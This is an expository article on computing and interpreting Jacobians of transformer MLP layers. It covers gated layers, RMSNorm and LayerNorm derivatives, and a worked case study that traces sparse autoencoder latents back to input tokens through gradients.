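# Jacobians and local linearization of transformer MLP layers

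## What an MLP layer computes and what a linear approximation of it says

Local linearization approximates a complicated function near a chosen input with a linear function, which is easier to analyze. Researchers who study large language models apply it mainly to the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard model's parameters and are hard to analyze with methods that work elsewhere in the network. The main tool is the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives that gives the rate at which each output of a layer changes with each input. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. Explaining why a model produced a particular word requires following the effects of early computations through many MLP layers, and a linear approximation is often the method that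 takes the least computation.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called an embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Every layer adds its output to the vector at each position, so this vector, called the residual stream, is the original embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

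An MLP layer works in three steps. It multiplies the residual stream vector x by a matrix W_in, which gives one number per neuron, the neuron's pre-activation. It applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each pre-activation. Then it multiplies the results by a second matrix, W_out, to get back to the width of the residual stream. Leaving out constant offsets (biases), which many recent models do without anyway:

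MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x)

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 model, for example, has 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. Each neuron has an input direction (its row of W_in) and an output direction (its column of W_out), and its activation determines how much of the output direction it adds to the stream.

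The oldest common choice for φ is ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Two similar but smooth functions have largely replaced it. GELU(z) = z Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Swish(z) = z σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Both are close to 0 for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. Both multiply the input by a factor between 0 and 1, which can be thought of as a gate that is more or less open.

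Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers that make the gate a separate reading of the input. In a gated MLP each neuron computes two linear readings of x, passes one of them through φ, and multiplies the two:

MLP(x) = W_out (φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here ⊙ means multiplication neuron by neuron. The layer is called GeGLU when φ is GELU and SwiGLU when φ is Swish. It needs three matrices instead of the plain layer's two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 for a fair comparison. After full pretraining, the log-perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error) was 1.633 for GeGLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU, against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU is now standard in open models, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as examples.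 The change matters for linearization because x now enters the layer twice. Even without φ, the layer would multiply two linear functions of x together, so it would still be nonlinear.

### Why path tracing stops at the MLP

The additive residual stream makes much of a transformer easy to analyze. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) points out that multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later layer shows how strongly the later layer responds to what the earlier one wrote. This calculation uses only the weights, so it needs no prompt.

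Attention fits the scheme if its weights are held fixed. An attention head computes weights A_ij, which set how much position i takes from position j, and then outputs at position i the sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j, where W_V and W_O are learned matrices. The weights depend nonlinearly on the input, but if one records them in a first run and holds them fixed in a second, the output is linear in the vectors x_j. In a model made only of attention layers (and setting aside normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer), the logits are then a linear function of the tokens. Elhage and colleagues expand that function into a sum with one term for each path from input to output. In a one-layer model, one path runs straight from embedding to unembedding, and its matrix mostly captures which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each attention head contributes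 another path, which a researcher can study separately because the terms are summed.

MLP layers break this additivity. Suppose that one attention head contributes +3 to the pre-activation of a ReLU neuron and a second head contributes −2. The neuron outputs 1. With only the first head it would output 3, and with only the second it would output 0, so the separate effects add up to 3, not 1. Whether the second head changes the output depends on the first head's contribution. No fixed matrix reproduces this dependence, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that one cannot linearize through MLP layers as one can through attention.

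For fixed attention weights in a one-layer model, the pre-activations are still a linear function of the tokens, and the effect of the last MLP layer's neurons on the logits is linear too (again setting normalization aside). The only nonlinearity is between these two steps, and it acts on each neuron separately. But as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda observed, an interpretable feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a path analysis either becomes too large to manage or mixes up what happens on one input with what happens in general.

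One response is to train a transcoder, a wider network with few units active at a time that learns to imitate an MLP layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a version whose units can write to several later layers. With attention weights and normalization held fixed, the direct interactions between units are linear, so path analysis works again. But their largest substitute matched the original's most likely next token on only about half of a set of test prompts, before the corrections they add when they study a single prompt. Using a toy model with a known correct answer, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also showed that such substitutes can turn a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, which reproduces the model's behavior but hides how the model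 produced it. Linearization keeps the original layer and needs no training, but each approximation is specific to one input.

### Jacobians, curvature and singular vectors

For a function f with several inputs and several outputs, the Jacobian J at a point x is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j. For example, the Jacobian of f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂, x₁²) at the point (2, 3) has rows (3, 2) and (4, 0), so a small increase in x₁ raises the first output by three times as much and the second by four times as much. When f has a single output, the Jacobian is a single row containing the entries of the gradient.

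The first-order Taylor approximation uses the Jacobian to predict the effect of a change d in the input:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J d

In the example, f(2, 3) = (6, 4). For d = (0.1, 0) the approximation predicts (6.3, 4.4), and the true value is (6.3, 4.41).

The missing 0.01 comes from curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the input moves. Each output of a function has its own Hessian, the matrix of its second partial derivatives. For the output x₁², the only nonzero entry is 2, and half of that times 0.1² is exactly 0.01. Doubling the step would quadruple the error. ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1, so a zero Hessian at the current input doesn't rule out a kink nearby.

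Jacobians have a second useful property, which the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) presents alongside the first: the Jacobian of a composition of functions is the product of the individual Jacobians. Replacing each MLP layer with its Jacobian at a given input therefore lets us analyze paths by matrix multiplication again, but only for that input.

The right singular vectors of a matrix are mutually perpendicular input directions, and the left singular vectors are the perpendicular output directions to which the matrix sends them. Each pair has a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches vectors along that input direction. For example, a matrix that sends (1, 0) to (0, 5) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) has (1, 0) as its first right singular vector, (0, 1) as its first left one, and 5 as its largest singular value. For a Jacobian, the first right singular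 vector is the direction in which a small input change of fixed size changes the output most.

### Patching, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

Three techniques come up repeatedly alongside Jacobians, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, survey all of them.

Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another prompt, reruns the model and measures the change in output. A researcher might copy activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and see which ones move the answer from Paris toward Rome.

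A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each of its units, called latents, is active on few inputs, and many seem to correspond to something a person can name.

Researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream to change the model's behavior. The vector may be too large for a linear approximation to predict its effect accurately.

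Patching requires a separate model run for every activation tested. Attribution patching avoids these runs by estimating each effect as the gradient of the output times the change in the activation, which is the same Taylor approximation. Sharkey and colleagues report that such approximations work well in practice, but that first-order attributions are sometimes poor.

### Three meanings of "linear"

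When a paper describes an MLP layer as linear, the term may refer to a tangent at one input, a best-fit linear map over many inputs, or an exact rewriting with the gates frozen. These differ even for a single Swish neuron. At a pre-activation of z = 2, the neuron's gate σ(2) is 0.881 and its output is 1.762.

The tangent at z = 2 has slope 1.091, so its formula is 1.762 + 1.091(z − 2). The best-fit line depends on the distribution of inputs. If pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, least squares gives 0.207 + 0.5z, which accounts for about 80% of the variance in the neuron's output. The frozen version holds the gate at 0.881 for every z, so its formula is 0.881z.

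| Pre-activation z | True output | Tangent at 2 | Best-fit line | Gate frozen at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.21 | 1.76 |
| 2.1 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.26 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.85 | 1.71 | 2.64 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −2.60 | −0.79 | −1.76 |

The tangent is the right choice for questions about small changes, such as which earlier direction would raise this neuron's output or roughly what a patch would do. It is the best of the three approximations near z = 2 but the worst at z = −2. It is also unsuitable for dividing an output among its inputs, because slope times input gives 2.18 at z = 2, while the neuron's output is 1.76. The same mismatch appears in whole models. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) multiplied the ordinary Jacobian of several language models by their input embeddings. The product did not match the output, but it matched almost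 exactly when gates, attention weights and normalization factors were frozen.

Freezing is suited to measuring how much each part of the input contributed to this output, with shares that add up to the whole. It is not suited to predicting how the output would change, since Golden notes that the match holds only at the input where the matrix was computed, not at nearby inputs. The table shows the reason at z = 2, where the frozen line has the correct value but a slope of 0.88 instead of the true 1.09, because it ignores the input's effect on its own gate. In a SwiGLU layer, Golden freezes the entire factor φ(W_gate x), so no part of the input gets credit for opening or closing the gate. Frozen attention has the same limitation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs cover the information that moves between positions but not why the model moved it.

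A best-fit linear map is useful for questions about a layer's behavior over a whole body of text, such as whether a single matrix could replace the layer to save computation. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) found that the best linear map explains 99.6% of the output variance of one MLP layer in GPT-2 and 22% of another's. This score depends on the distribution of inputs, and according to *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), replacing the upstream blocks makes the fit worse. The score is also a poor guide to the tangent at any given token. A ReLU neuron, for example, is linear on each side of its kink, so its tangent can be exact over a wide range of inputs even though the best single line through both sides is wrong almost everywhere.

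## Computing the Jacobian of an MLP layer

The Jacobian of an MLP layer has a short formula that needs only the layer's weights and the pre-activations from one forward pass. Automatic differentiation, which training libraries use to compute gradients, gives the same numbers, but the formula shows what each neuron contributes. It also reveals two choices that change the result: whether to differentiate through the normalization before the layer, and whether to keep the constant term of the linearization.

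### The plain MLP

With its biases included, a plain layer computes z = W_in x + b_in, then a = φ(z), then y = W_out a + b_out. The Jacobian of the first step is W_in and that of the last is W_out. In the middle step each activation depends only on its own neuron's pre-activation, so the Jacobian is diagonal, with the slopes φ′(z) on the diagonal. The chain rule multiplies the three:

J = W_out diag(φ′(z)) W_in

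Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, derive the same Jacobian entry by entry for GPT-2-style layers. The entry in row i and column j is the sum over neurons k of W_out[i,k] φ′(z_k) W_in[k,j]. The Jacobian is therefore a sum of one matrix per neuron, the outer product of the neuron's output and input directions, scaled by its slope φ′(z_k). Only the slopes depend on the input. For GELU, the slope is Φ(z) + z p(z), where p is the standard normal density, and it ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. Neurons with very negative pre-activations have slopes near 0 and contribute almost nothing to the Jacobian.

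### A two-neuron example and its intercept

An MLP with two GELU neurons and no biases receives the input x = (1, 1). The rows of W_in are (1, 0) and (1, −1), and the layer's single output is the sum of the two activations. The pre-activations are 1 and 0. GELU(1) is 0.841 and GELU(0) is 0, so the output is 0.841.

The slopes are 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083 for the neuron at 1 and 0.5 for the neuron at 0, which gives

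J = 1.083 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, −1) = (1.583, −0.5)

The neuron at 0 adds nothing to the output, but it contributes the entire second entry of the Jacobian, so someone who looked only at the most active neurons would miss this contribution.

Multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives 1.583 − 0.5 = 1.083, not 0.841, because the tangent has an intercept:

f(x + d) ≈ J (x + d) + c, where c = f(x) − J x

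Here c is −0.242. Without biases, a GELU neuron contributes −z² p(z) times its output weight to the intercept. The factor −z² p(z) is zero at z = 0, nearly zero for large positive or negative z, and at most 0.29 in size. A ReLU neuron without a bias contributes nothing.

The intercept cancels when we compare the layer's outputs at two nearby inputs, so we can ignore it when studying small changes. As Farnik and colleagues remark, the slope of a linear function determines everything about the relationship except a constant. But dropping that constant introduces an error when we use J x to approximate the output itself. In the example, the error is 0.242 even when the input does not change.

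### The gated MLP

In a gated layer, write g = W_gate x and u = W_up x for the two linear readings. Neuron k has activation φ(g_k) u_k, and since both factors depend on x, the product rule gives two terms:

change in activation = φ′(g_k) u_k × (change in g_k) + φ(g_k) × (change in u_k)

Stacking the neurons and multiplying by W_out (which papers on gated layers usually call W_down) gives

J = W_out [diag(φ′(g) ⊙ u) W_gate + diag(φ(g)) W_up]

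*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) uses this formula for SwiGLU layers, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses it for GeGLU layers. The W_gate term accounts for how the input changes the gate values φ(g). Freezing those values leaves only the W_up term, which is the effect of the input when the gates are fixed.

A plain neuron always contributes the same input direction to the Jacobian, and only its scale changes. A gated neuron's input direction can change, because it mixes two weight rows in proportions that depend on x. When g_k is large and positive, φ(g_k) is close to g_k and its slope is close to 1, so the neuron's gradient is roughly u_k times its gate row plus g_k times its up row. Shabalin and Piotrowski found two about equally common kinds of strong activation, both with g_k positive. The gradient lies near the sum of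 the two rows when u_k is positive and near their difference when u_k is negative. Since the rows are nearly perpendicular in the models they surveyed, the same neuron can have almost unrelated input directions on different tokens.

The intercept is also much larger for a gated layer. A neuron with an open gate computes approximately g_k u_k, a product of two linear functions of x. Doubling x quadruples this product, so its gradient times x is exactly twice its value. For a Swish gate at g_k = 2, the ratio is 2.24. Treating J x as the layer's output can therefore overstate that output by a factor of two or more.

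### Differentiating through normalization or freezing it

Since most current models normalize the stream before the MLP reads it, the Jacobian with respect to the stream is the MLP's Jacobian, taken at the normalized input, times the Jacobian of the normalization. RMSNorm, the most common version, divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ:

N(x) = γ ⊙ x / r, where r = √(mean(x²) + ε)

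The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose the stream, of width n, moves by a small vector v. The numerator changes by v, and r changes by (x·v)/(n r). The quotient rule then gives a change in x/r of v/r − x (x·v)/(n r³), or as a matrix with the gain included:

J_N = diag(γ) (1/r) (I − x xᵀ/(n r²))

If we neglect ε, n r² is the squared length of x, and the bracket is a projection that removes the part of v parallel to x. That part drops out because stretching x doesn't change its normalized version. With r frozen, the x xᵀ term disappears, leaving only diag(γ)/r, which rescales v without removing anything. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) derives both matrices with the gain set to 1 and uses the frozen one as a control to separate the effect of the rescaling from that of the projection.

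The two-neuron example shows how much the Jacobian can depend on whether r is frozen. If an RMSNorm with gain 1 is placed before it, the input (1, 1) is unchanged because its root mean square is 1, and the output is still 0.841. With r frozen, the Jacobian is still (1.583, −0.5). Differentiating through the normalization removes the part parallel to (1, 1) by subtracting the average of the two entries, 0.542, from each, which gives (1.042, −1.042). The output is now about twice as sensitive to the second coordinate as before, and J x is 0.

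If J x is zero, the attributions J x_i of the parts that add up to the stream must also sum to zero, so any positive contributions are offset by negative ones, however large the MLP's output is. A researcher who wants shares of the output therefore has to freeze r and also deal with the gates. To predict the effect of a real edit to the stream, one should differentiate through the normalization, because the model will recompute r after the edit. If the edit is to the normalized vector itself, neither version of J_N applies.

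The two versions agree for directions perpendicular to x. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream is nearly perpendicular to x, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. Everett found that the choice of version barely changed the overall rank of Jacobians in randomly initialized networks. But a particular feature direction can have a much larger component along x, so the choice can still affect a single attribution.

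LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean μ of the entries before dividing by their standard deviation s. *KiteNorm* builds its Jacobian up from these steps, and *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) gives the result with the gain included:

J_LN = diag(γ) (1/s) (I − 1 1ᵀ/n − x̃ x̃ᵀ/n)

Here 1 is the vector of ones and x̃ = (x − μ1)/s. *KiteNorm* (2026) proves that the two subtracted terms are projections onto perpendicular directions. The matrix therefore removes both the all-ones direction and the direction of the centered input. Since x is a combination of the two, J_LN x is again zero. When freezing LayerNorm, one should freeze only s, because subtracting the mean is already linear and freezing μ as well would leave an extra constant that the Jacobian does not capture.

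With ε included, the parallel part is not completely deleted. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) shows that for LayerNorm, a fraction ε/(q + ε) of it remains, where q is the mean square of the centered input. This fraction is negligible for ε = 10⁻⁵ and q = 1, but it rises to one half when q is as small as ε.

Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 also normalize the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, which multiplies the MLP's Jacobian on the left by another normalization Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski left this normalization out of their comparisons of Gemma Jacobians because, in many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features aligned with the normalization's weights would have dominated the result. The MLP is a branch whose output is added to the stream, so the stream after the layer is x + MLP(N(x)) and its Jacobian is the identity plus the branch's Jacobian. Jaca and colleagues point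 out that the identity carries forward exactly the component that the normalization N removes from the branch.

Papers differ in whether they include the derivative of the normalization before the MLP, so readers have to check what each one did. For example, *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) includes it for Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 but omits it for Llama and Mistral models, where including it either made no difference or made the method slightly less stable.

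### Products with a vector instead of the full matrix

Most questions about a layer concern one direction at a time, and answering them doesn't require the full matrix. A Jacobian-vector product, J v, is the change in the whole output when the input moves along v. For a plain layer,

J v = W_out (φ′(z) ⊙ (W_in v))

To compute Jv, we work from right to left: we multiply v by W_in, scale each neuron by its slope, and multiply by W_out. To compute a vector-Jacobian product, wᵀJ, we start with an output direction w, multiply by W_outᵀ, scale by the slopes, and multiply by W_inᵀ. The result is the gradient of w·y with respect to the input, which points in the input direction that most increases the output's component along w. The two-neuron example has only one output, so a single vector-Jacobian product with w = 1 returns the whole Jacobian.

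For RMSNorm, *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation* gives a formula that avoids building a matrix there too. To pass a gradient w back through the normalization, let h = γ ⊙ w and x̂ = x/r, and compute

(1/r) (h − x̂ × (x̂·h)/n)

Note that the gain comes before the projection here, while in a forward product J_N v it comes after.

Automatic differentiation provides both products. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that forward mode computes J v in a single forward pass. If v has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the result is one column of J, so the full matrix takes one pass per input dimension. Reverse mode, which includes ordinary backpropagation, computes wᵀJ in one forward and one backward pass. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) notes that reverse mode requires more resources than forward mode because it must keep a record of the forward pass.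 According to *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), the memory for this record grows with the number of intermediate values, whereas forward mode needs almost none. The record is small for a single MLP layer, but for a whole model on a long prompt its size can determine which mode is practical.

In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and each gated MLP layer has 14,336 neurons. The counts below are for one token in one layer, with g and u already stored from the forward pass.

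| Quantity | Multiplications | Numbers in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer output | 176 million | 4,096 |
| J v or wᵀJ | 176 million | 4,096 |
| Full J, one product per dimension | 722 billion | 16.8 million |
| Full J, from the formula | 241 billion | 16.8 million |

The formula takes less computation than repeated products because it combines W_gate and W_up before the computationally intensive multiplication by W_out. Farnik and colleagues save much more computation by restricting a formula to the few active latents of two sparse autoencoders. Storage is often a tighter limit than computation. At 32 bits per number, one Jacobian takes 67 megabytes, so keeping one for every token of a 1,000-token prompt in all 32 layers would take about 2.1 terabytes.

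Computing all the singular values, or comparing two Jacobians entry by entry on many tokens, requires the full matrix. Power iteration can find the largest singular value using only Jacobian-vector and vector-Jacobian products. It starts from a random vector v, computes J v, multiplies the result by Jᵀ with a vector-Jacobian product, rescales to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along each right singular vector by the square of its singular value, so the vector turns toward the direction of strongest amplification. Jaca and colleagues used 50 rounds of this for attention layers, whose Jacobian couples all positions and is too large to store. For MLP layers they built the full matrix, one token at a time. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the largest singular value of the MLP Jacobian was above 1 in every layer, so each MLP layer amplifies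 at least some small changes to its input.

Some summaries of the Jacobian J can be estimated without computing it. One is the average squared amplification of a random unit vector, which equals the sum of the squared entries of J divided by n. Jaca and colleagues approximate it from the sizes of the three weight matrices and the mean squares of φ(g) and φ′(g) ⊙ u, assuming that different neurons' weight rows are roughly uncorrelated. Their estimate followed the exact value across the layers, with the largest discrepancy in the second and third, where a few outlier tokens raised the average.

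### Checks

A finite-difference test catches most mistakes. It runs the layer at x + hv and x − hv for a few random directions v and a small h, then compares the difference in outputs, divided by 2h, with J v. In the two-neuron example, with v = (1, 0) and h = 0.01, this gives 1.583, the correct first entry. Using only the forward step gives 1.589 because the curvature no longer cancels. For ReLU layers, a mismatch may only mean that a neuron's kink lies between the two points, and a smaller h should fix that.

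However, rounding limits how small the step can be. Near 1, adjacent 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.001 apart (0.008 in bfloat16), so a step of 0.0001 disappears in rounding and the estimated derivative is 0. Jaca and colleagues saw this limit in a whole model. As they shrank the initial perturbation, the perturbation in the middle layers shrank in proportion, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, until rounding error dominated at about 0.0005. The test is best run in 64-bit arithmetic, where h = 10⁻⁵ should give about ten correct digits in the small example.

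Precision also determines how closely two calculations of the same quantity should agree. Everett assembled a network's Jacobian from those of its blocks and matched automatic differentiation to a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁵. Golden's frozen reconstructions had errors of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit. An error of 10⁻³ is therefore normal in 16-bit arithmetic, but in 32-bit it probably means that a nonlinear term was not frozen.

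Multiplying the Jacobian by the stream vector x quickly shows which version the code computed. The product is almost zero if the code differentiates through the normalization. If r is frozen and the Jacobian covers only the normalization step, the product should equal the normalized vector before any bias is added. If everything is frozen and the layer has no biases, the product should equal the layer's output.

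Biases cause errors that are easy to overlook. GPT-2 and the Pythia models have biases, while Llama does not. The output bias affects only the intercept. The input bias also affects the Jacobian, because it shifts the pre-activations at which we evaluate the slopes. In the two-neuron example, a bias of −1 on the neuron with row (1, 0) would move its pre-activation from 1 to 0 and its slope from 1.083 to 0.5, changing the Jacobian to (1, −0.5). LayerNorm's additive offset affects the Jacobian in the same way, since W_in multiplies it along with the rest of the normalized vector.

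The code should also use the slope of the same activation function that the model runs. Gemma models, for instance, use a tanh-based approximation to GELU. At z = 1, its slope is 1.0830, compared with 1.0833 for exact GELU. This difference is too small to affect an interpretation, but it is large enough to make a 64-bit comparison fail, which could lead someone to search for a nonexistent bug.

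## Tracing a feature back through an MLP with its gradient

A vector-Jacobian product turns a direction in an MLP layer's output into a direction in its input. Researchers have used this to study what activates a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent.

The idea came from work on whole-model outputs. *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023) starts with a score that is linear in the logits, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", and carries it backward through the attention heads' matrices, using the gradients of any nonlinear layers along the way. Others had used such gradients to speed up patching, but Dunefsky and Cohan interpreted the gradient itself as a direction the model reads. In early 2024, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda applied the same idea to SAE latents (which they called features) in a two-week research sprint.

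### From a latent to a direction in the residual stream

A latent reads the MLP's output y through one row w of the SAE's encoder matrix. The dot product w·y is its raw score, and the SAE then applies a bias and a ReLU to get the latent's activation. The team ignored these last two steps and differentiated the raw score with respect to the MLP's input, on one token of one prompt where the latent was strongly active. For a plain MLP, leaving normalization aside, this gives

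v = Jᵀ w = W_inᵀ (φ′(z) ⊙ (W_outᵀ w))

If the SAE reads the neuron activations instead of the layer's output, W_outᵀ drops out.

Since v is a direction in the residual stream, the additive methods that stop at an MLP can be applied to it. The dot product of v with any earlier component's output estimates how much that component contributes to the score. The team also took the dot product of v with every token embedding in the vocabulary, which they called de-embedding. The highest-scoring tokens should be those that activate the latent most directly. To trace attention, they multiplied v by the transpose of a head's W_O W_V and de-embedded the result, which ranks the tokens that would activate the latent if the head attended to them. In a two-layer model, they compared v with the output directions of the first layer's latents.

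The two-neuron example from the previous section shows how de-embedding can misrank tokens. At the input (1, 1), v was (1.583, −0.5). Suppose three tokens have the embeddings (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, −2). De-embedding scores them 1.08, 3.17 and 1.00, while the layer's true outputs are 0.84, 3.91 and 1.95. The top token is correct, but the other two are reversed. This happens because the embedding (0, −2) moves the second neuron's pre-activation from 0 to 2, where its slope is 1.09, but v uses only the slope at 0, which is 0.5.

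One gradient is enough to score every token in the vocabulary, which would otherwise take a forward pass per token. However, v may differ between prompts.

### A latent that also responded to a Hindi character

The team worked with GELU-1L and GELU-2L, two of Nanda's toy language models, which have one and two layers respectively. Both have a 512-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each SAE had 16,384 latents. The team studied five latents, chosen without a strict rule, and reported every case they began rather than only the successes. The results still cover only a few latents in very small models.

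The first latent, in GELU-1L, looked simple because the examples that activated it most were nearly all the token `('`, an opening parenthesis and quotation mark, in Python code. De-embedding ranked `('` first, as expected, but also gave a high score to ह, a Hindi character. A prompt containing ह did activate the latent, though less than `('` did, which would have been hard to predict from the top examples. The cause is unclear, since several other tokens have embeddings closer to that of `('` but don't activate the latent.

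Other tokens scored high but had little or no effect. For one attention head, the top token was "Illustration", which had no effect in the prompts the team tried. For another head, the single quotation mark scored high but contributed little on a real example, because the head hardly attended to it. De-embedding through a head ignores how tokens compete for attention. In this example, the quotation mark's attention score before the softmax was 51.15, against 63.86 for a competing token, which gives the competitor over 300,000 times as much weight.

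The method also missed tokens that mattered. A second latent responded to "it is", especially after punctuation. A full stop before "It is" raised its activation from 1.82 to 1.90, yet the full stop ranked only 9,097th for the head that seemed to respond to punctuation. The fragment "stitial" was among the same head's top tokens, and "stitial it is" did produce a higher activation than "then it is" (1.52 compared with 1.39). A de-embedding is therefore best used as a list of candidates to check with forward passes, and a low rank is weak evidence that a token doesn't matter.

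### A latent for which the gradient missed attention

Another GELU-1L latent responded to `'t`, the end of words like "doesn't", and more weakly to misspellings such as "dont". De-embedding matched this pattern well, with `'t` as the top token, followed by tokens such as "wont", "didnt" and "not".

The gradient also suggested that attention hardly mattered. On one example, the contributions of all tokens except the start-of-text marker summed to only 0.34. The team checked this with a resample ablation, a form of activation patching. When they replaced the attention output with the output from a prompt on which the latent was inactive, the latent's activation changed by 1.12.

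The two numbers measure slightly different things. The attribution left out the start-of-text marker and the attention bias, while the ablation measured the difference between two complete attention outputs. The ablation still contradicts the conclusion that attention was irrelevant. The team suggests that the results disagree because replacing the attention output changes the neurons' slopes, which the gradient holds fixed.

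### How well one gradient describes other inputs

To test how well a single gradient applies to other inputs, the team took v from an example that strongly activated the `'t` latent and added it to the MLP's input on other prompts. Each prompt was "The quick brown fox" followed by one more word. They also computed the gradient at each of these words and compared it with the gradient at "doesn't", once with the normalization frozen and once differentiating through it.

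| Last word | Raw score | Score after adding v | Increase | Cosine with "doesn't", frozen | Cosine with "doesn't", differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The vector raises the score in every row, but the increase is more than twice as large for "dont" as for "testing". If the score were a linear function of the stream, the increase would be the same in every row. Its size depends on how close the input already is to activating the latent. The cosines rise in the same order.

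A GELU-2L latent gave a similar result. It responded to the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary, as in `{'name': '`. The team computed gradients on 48 examples spread across the range of the latent's raw scores. The average cosine between two gradients was 0.70 among the 24 highest-scoring examples, 0.31 among the 24 lowest, and 0.11 between the two groups. Similarity rose abruptly at about the point where the latent became active. The SAE's own ReLU can't have caused this, because the team left it out of the derivative. They proposed that strongly activating inputs lie in a cluster where the MLP behaves similarly. The formula for v makes this plausible, because two inputs give similar gradients when the neurons that matter for the latent's score have similar slopes on both.

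The team tested the individual predictions on the same latent. They added each first-layer latent's output direction, one at a time, to the stream before the second MLP and compared the change in score with the change the gradient predicted. The predictions were very accurate on `{'name': '`, where the latent is strongly active, but useless on `{'name': testing testing`, where it is inactive.

Even at a strongly activating input, the gradient may not predict the effect of swapping in another token, because that token's embedding may be too far away. For the direct path from the embeddings to the second MLP, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all unrelated to dictionaries, and the expected quotation mark ranked 159th. The team tested some of these odd tokens by changing only what the MLP received along the direct path. Replacing the quotation mark with "corro" raised the activation by 0.11,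 so that token's high score was partly justified. When the team moved the input gradually from the quotation mark's embedding toward that of "VERY", the activation first rose, as the gradient predicted, then leveled off and fell. The gradient therefore predicted the effect of a small step but not of the full replacement. The small-step prediction has little practical meaning, since the model never receives an embedding partway between two tokens.

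Nanda warns more generally in *Attribution Patching* that a linear approximation predicts almost no effect where a neuron is saturated (its slope is close to zero), even if a larger change would move the neuron out of that region. Dunefsky and Cohan had tried to avoid this problem by taking one input with a strongly negative score and one with a strongly positive score, then computing the gradient at a point between them where the score was zero. In the 2024 case studies, the team instead differentiated at strongly activating inputs, where gradients agreed best with each other. That agreement does not rule out saturation, because the same neurons could be saturated on all of those inputs.

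### Whether to freeze the normalization

In the table above, freezing the normalization raises the cosine for "testing" from 0.32 to 0.77. Differentiating through the normalization removes the part of v parallel to the stream. In a small model, the current token's embedding makes up much of the stream, and the v for a `'t` latent must point partly along the embedding of `'t`. The derivative therefore removes some of the direction the researcher is looking for, and a different part of it on each token.

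This problem may be smaller in larger models, because a typical direction is almost perpendicular to the residual stream vector when the stream is wide. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, Dunefsky and Cohan computed three directions with and without differentiating through LayerNorm, and the lowest cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.998.

The researchers recommended freezing, but their ablations only partly support this. For each latent, they set the token embedding or the attention output to zero, measured the change in activation, and compared it with the contribution v assigned to that component. They did this on the 200 examples that activated the latent most strongly and on 200 examples spread over the range of activations.

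| Latent | Version that agreed better with ablation |
|---|---|
| `('` | Little difference |
| "it is" | Differentiated; the frozen version failed completely |
| `'t` | Differentiated, especially on the spread-out examples |
| "is" in theology and politics | Frozen, on the spread-out examples |
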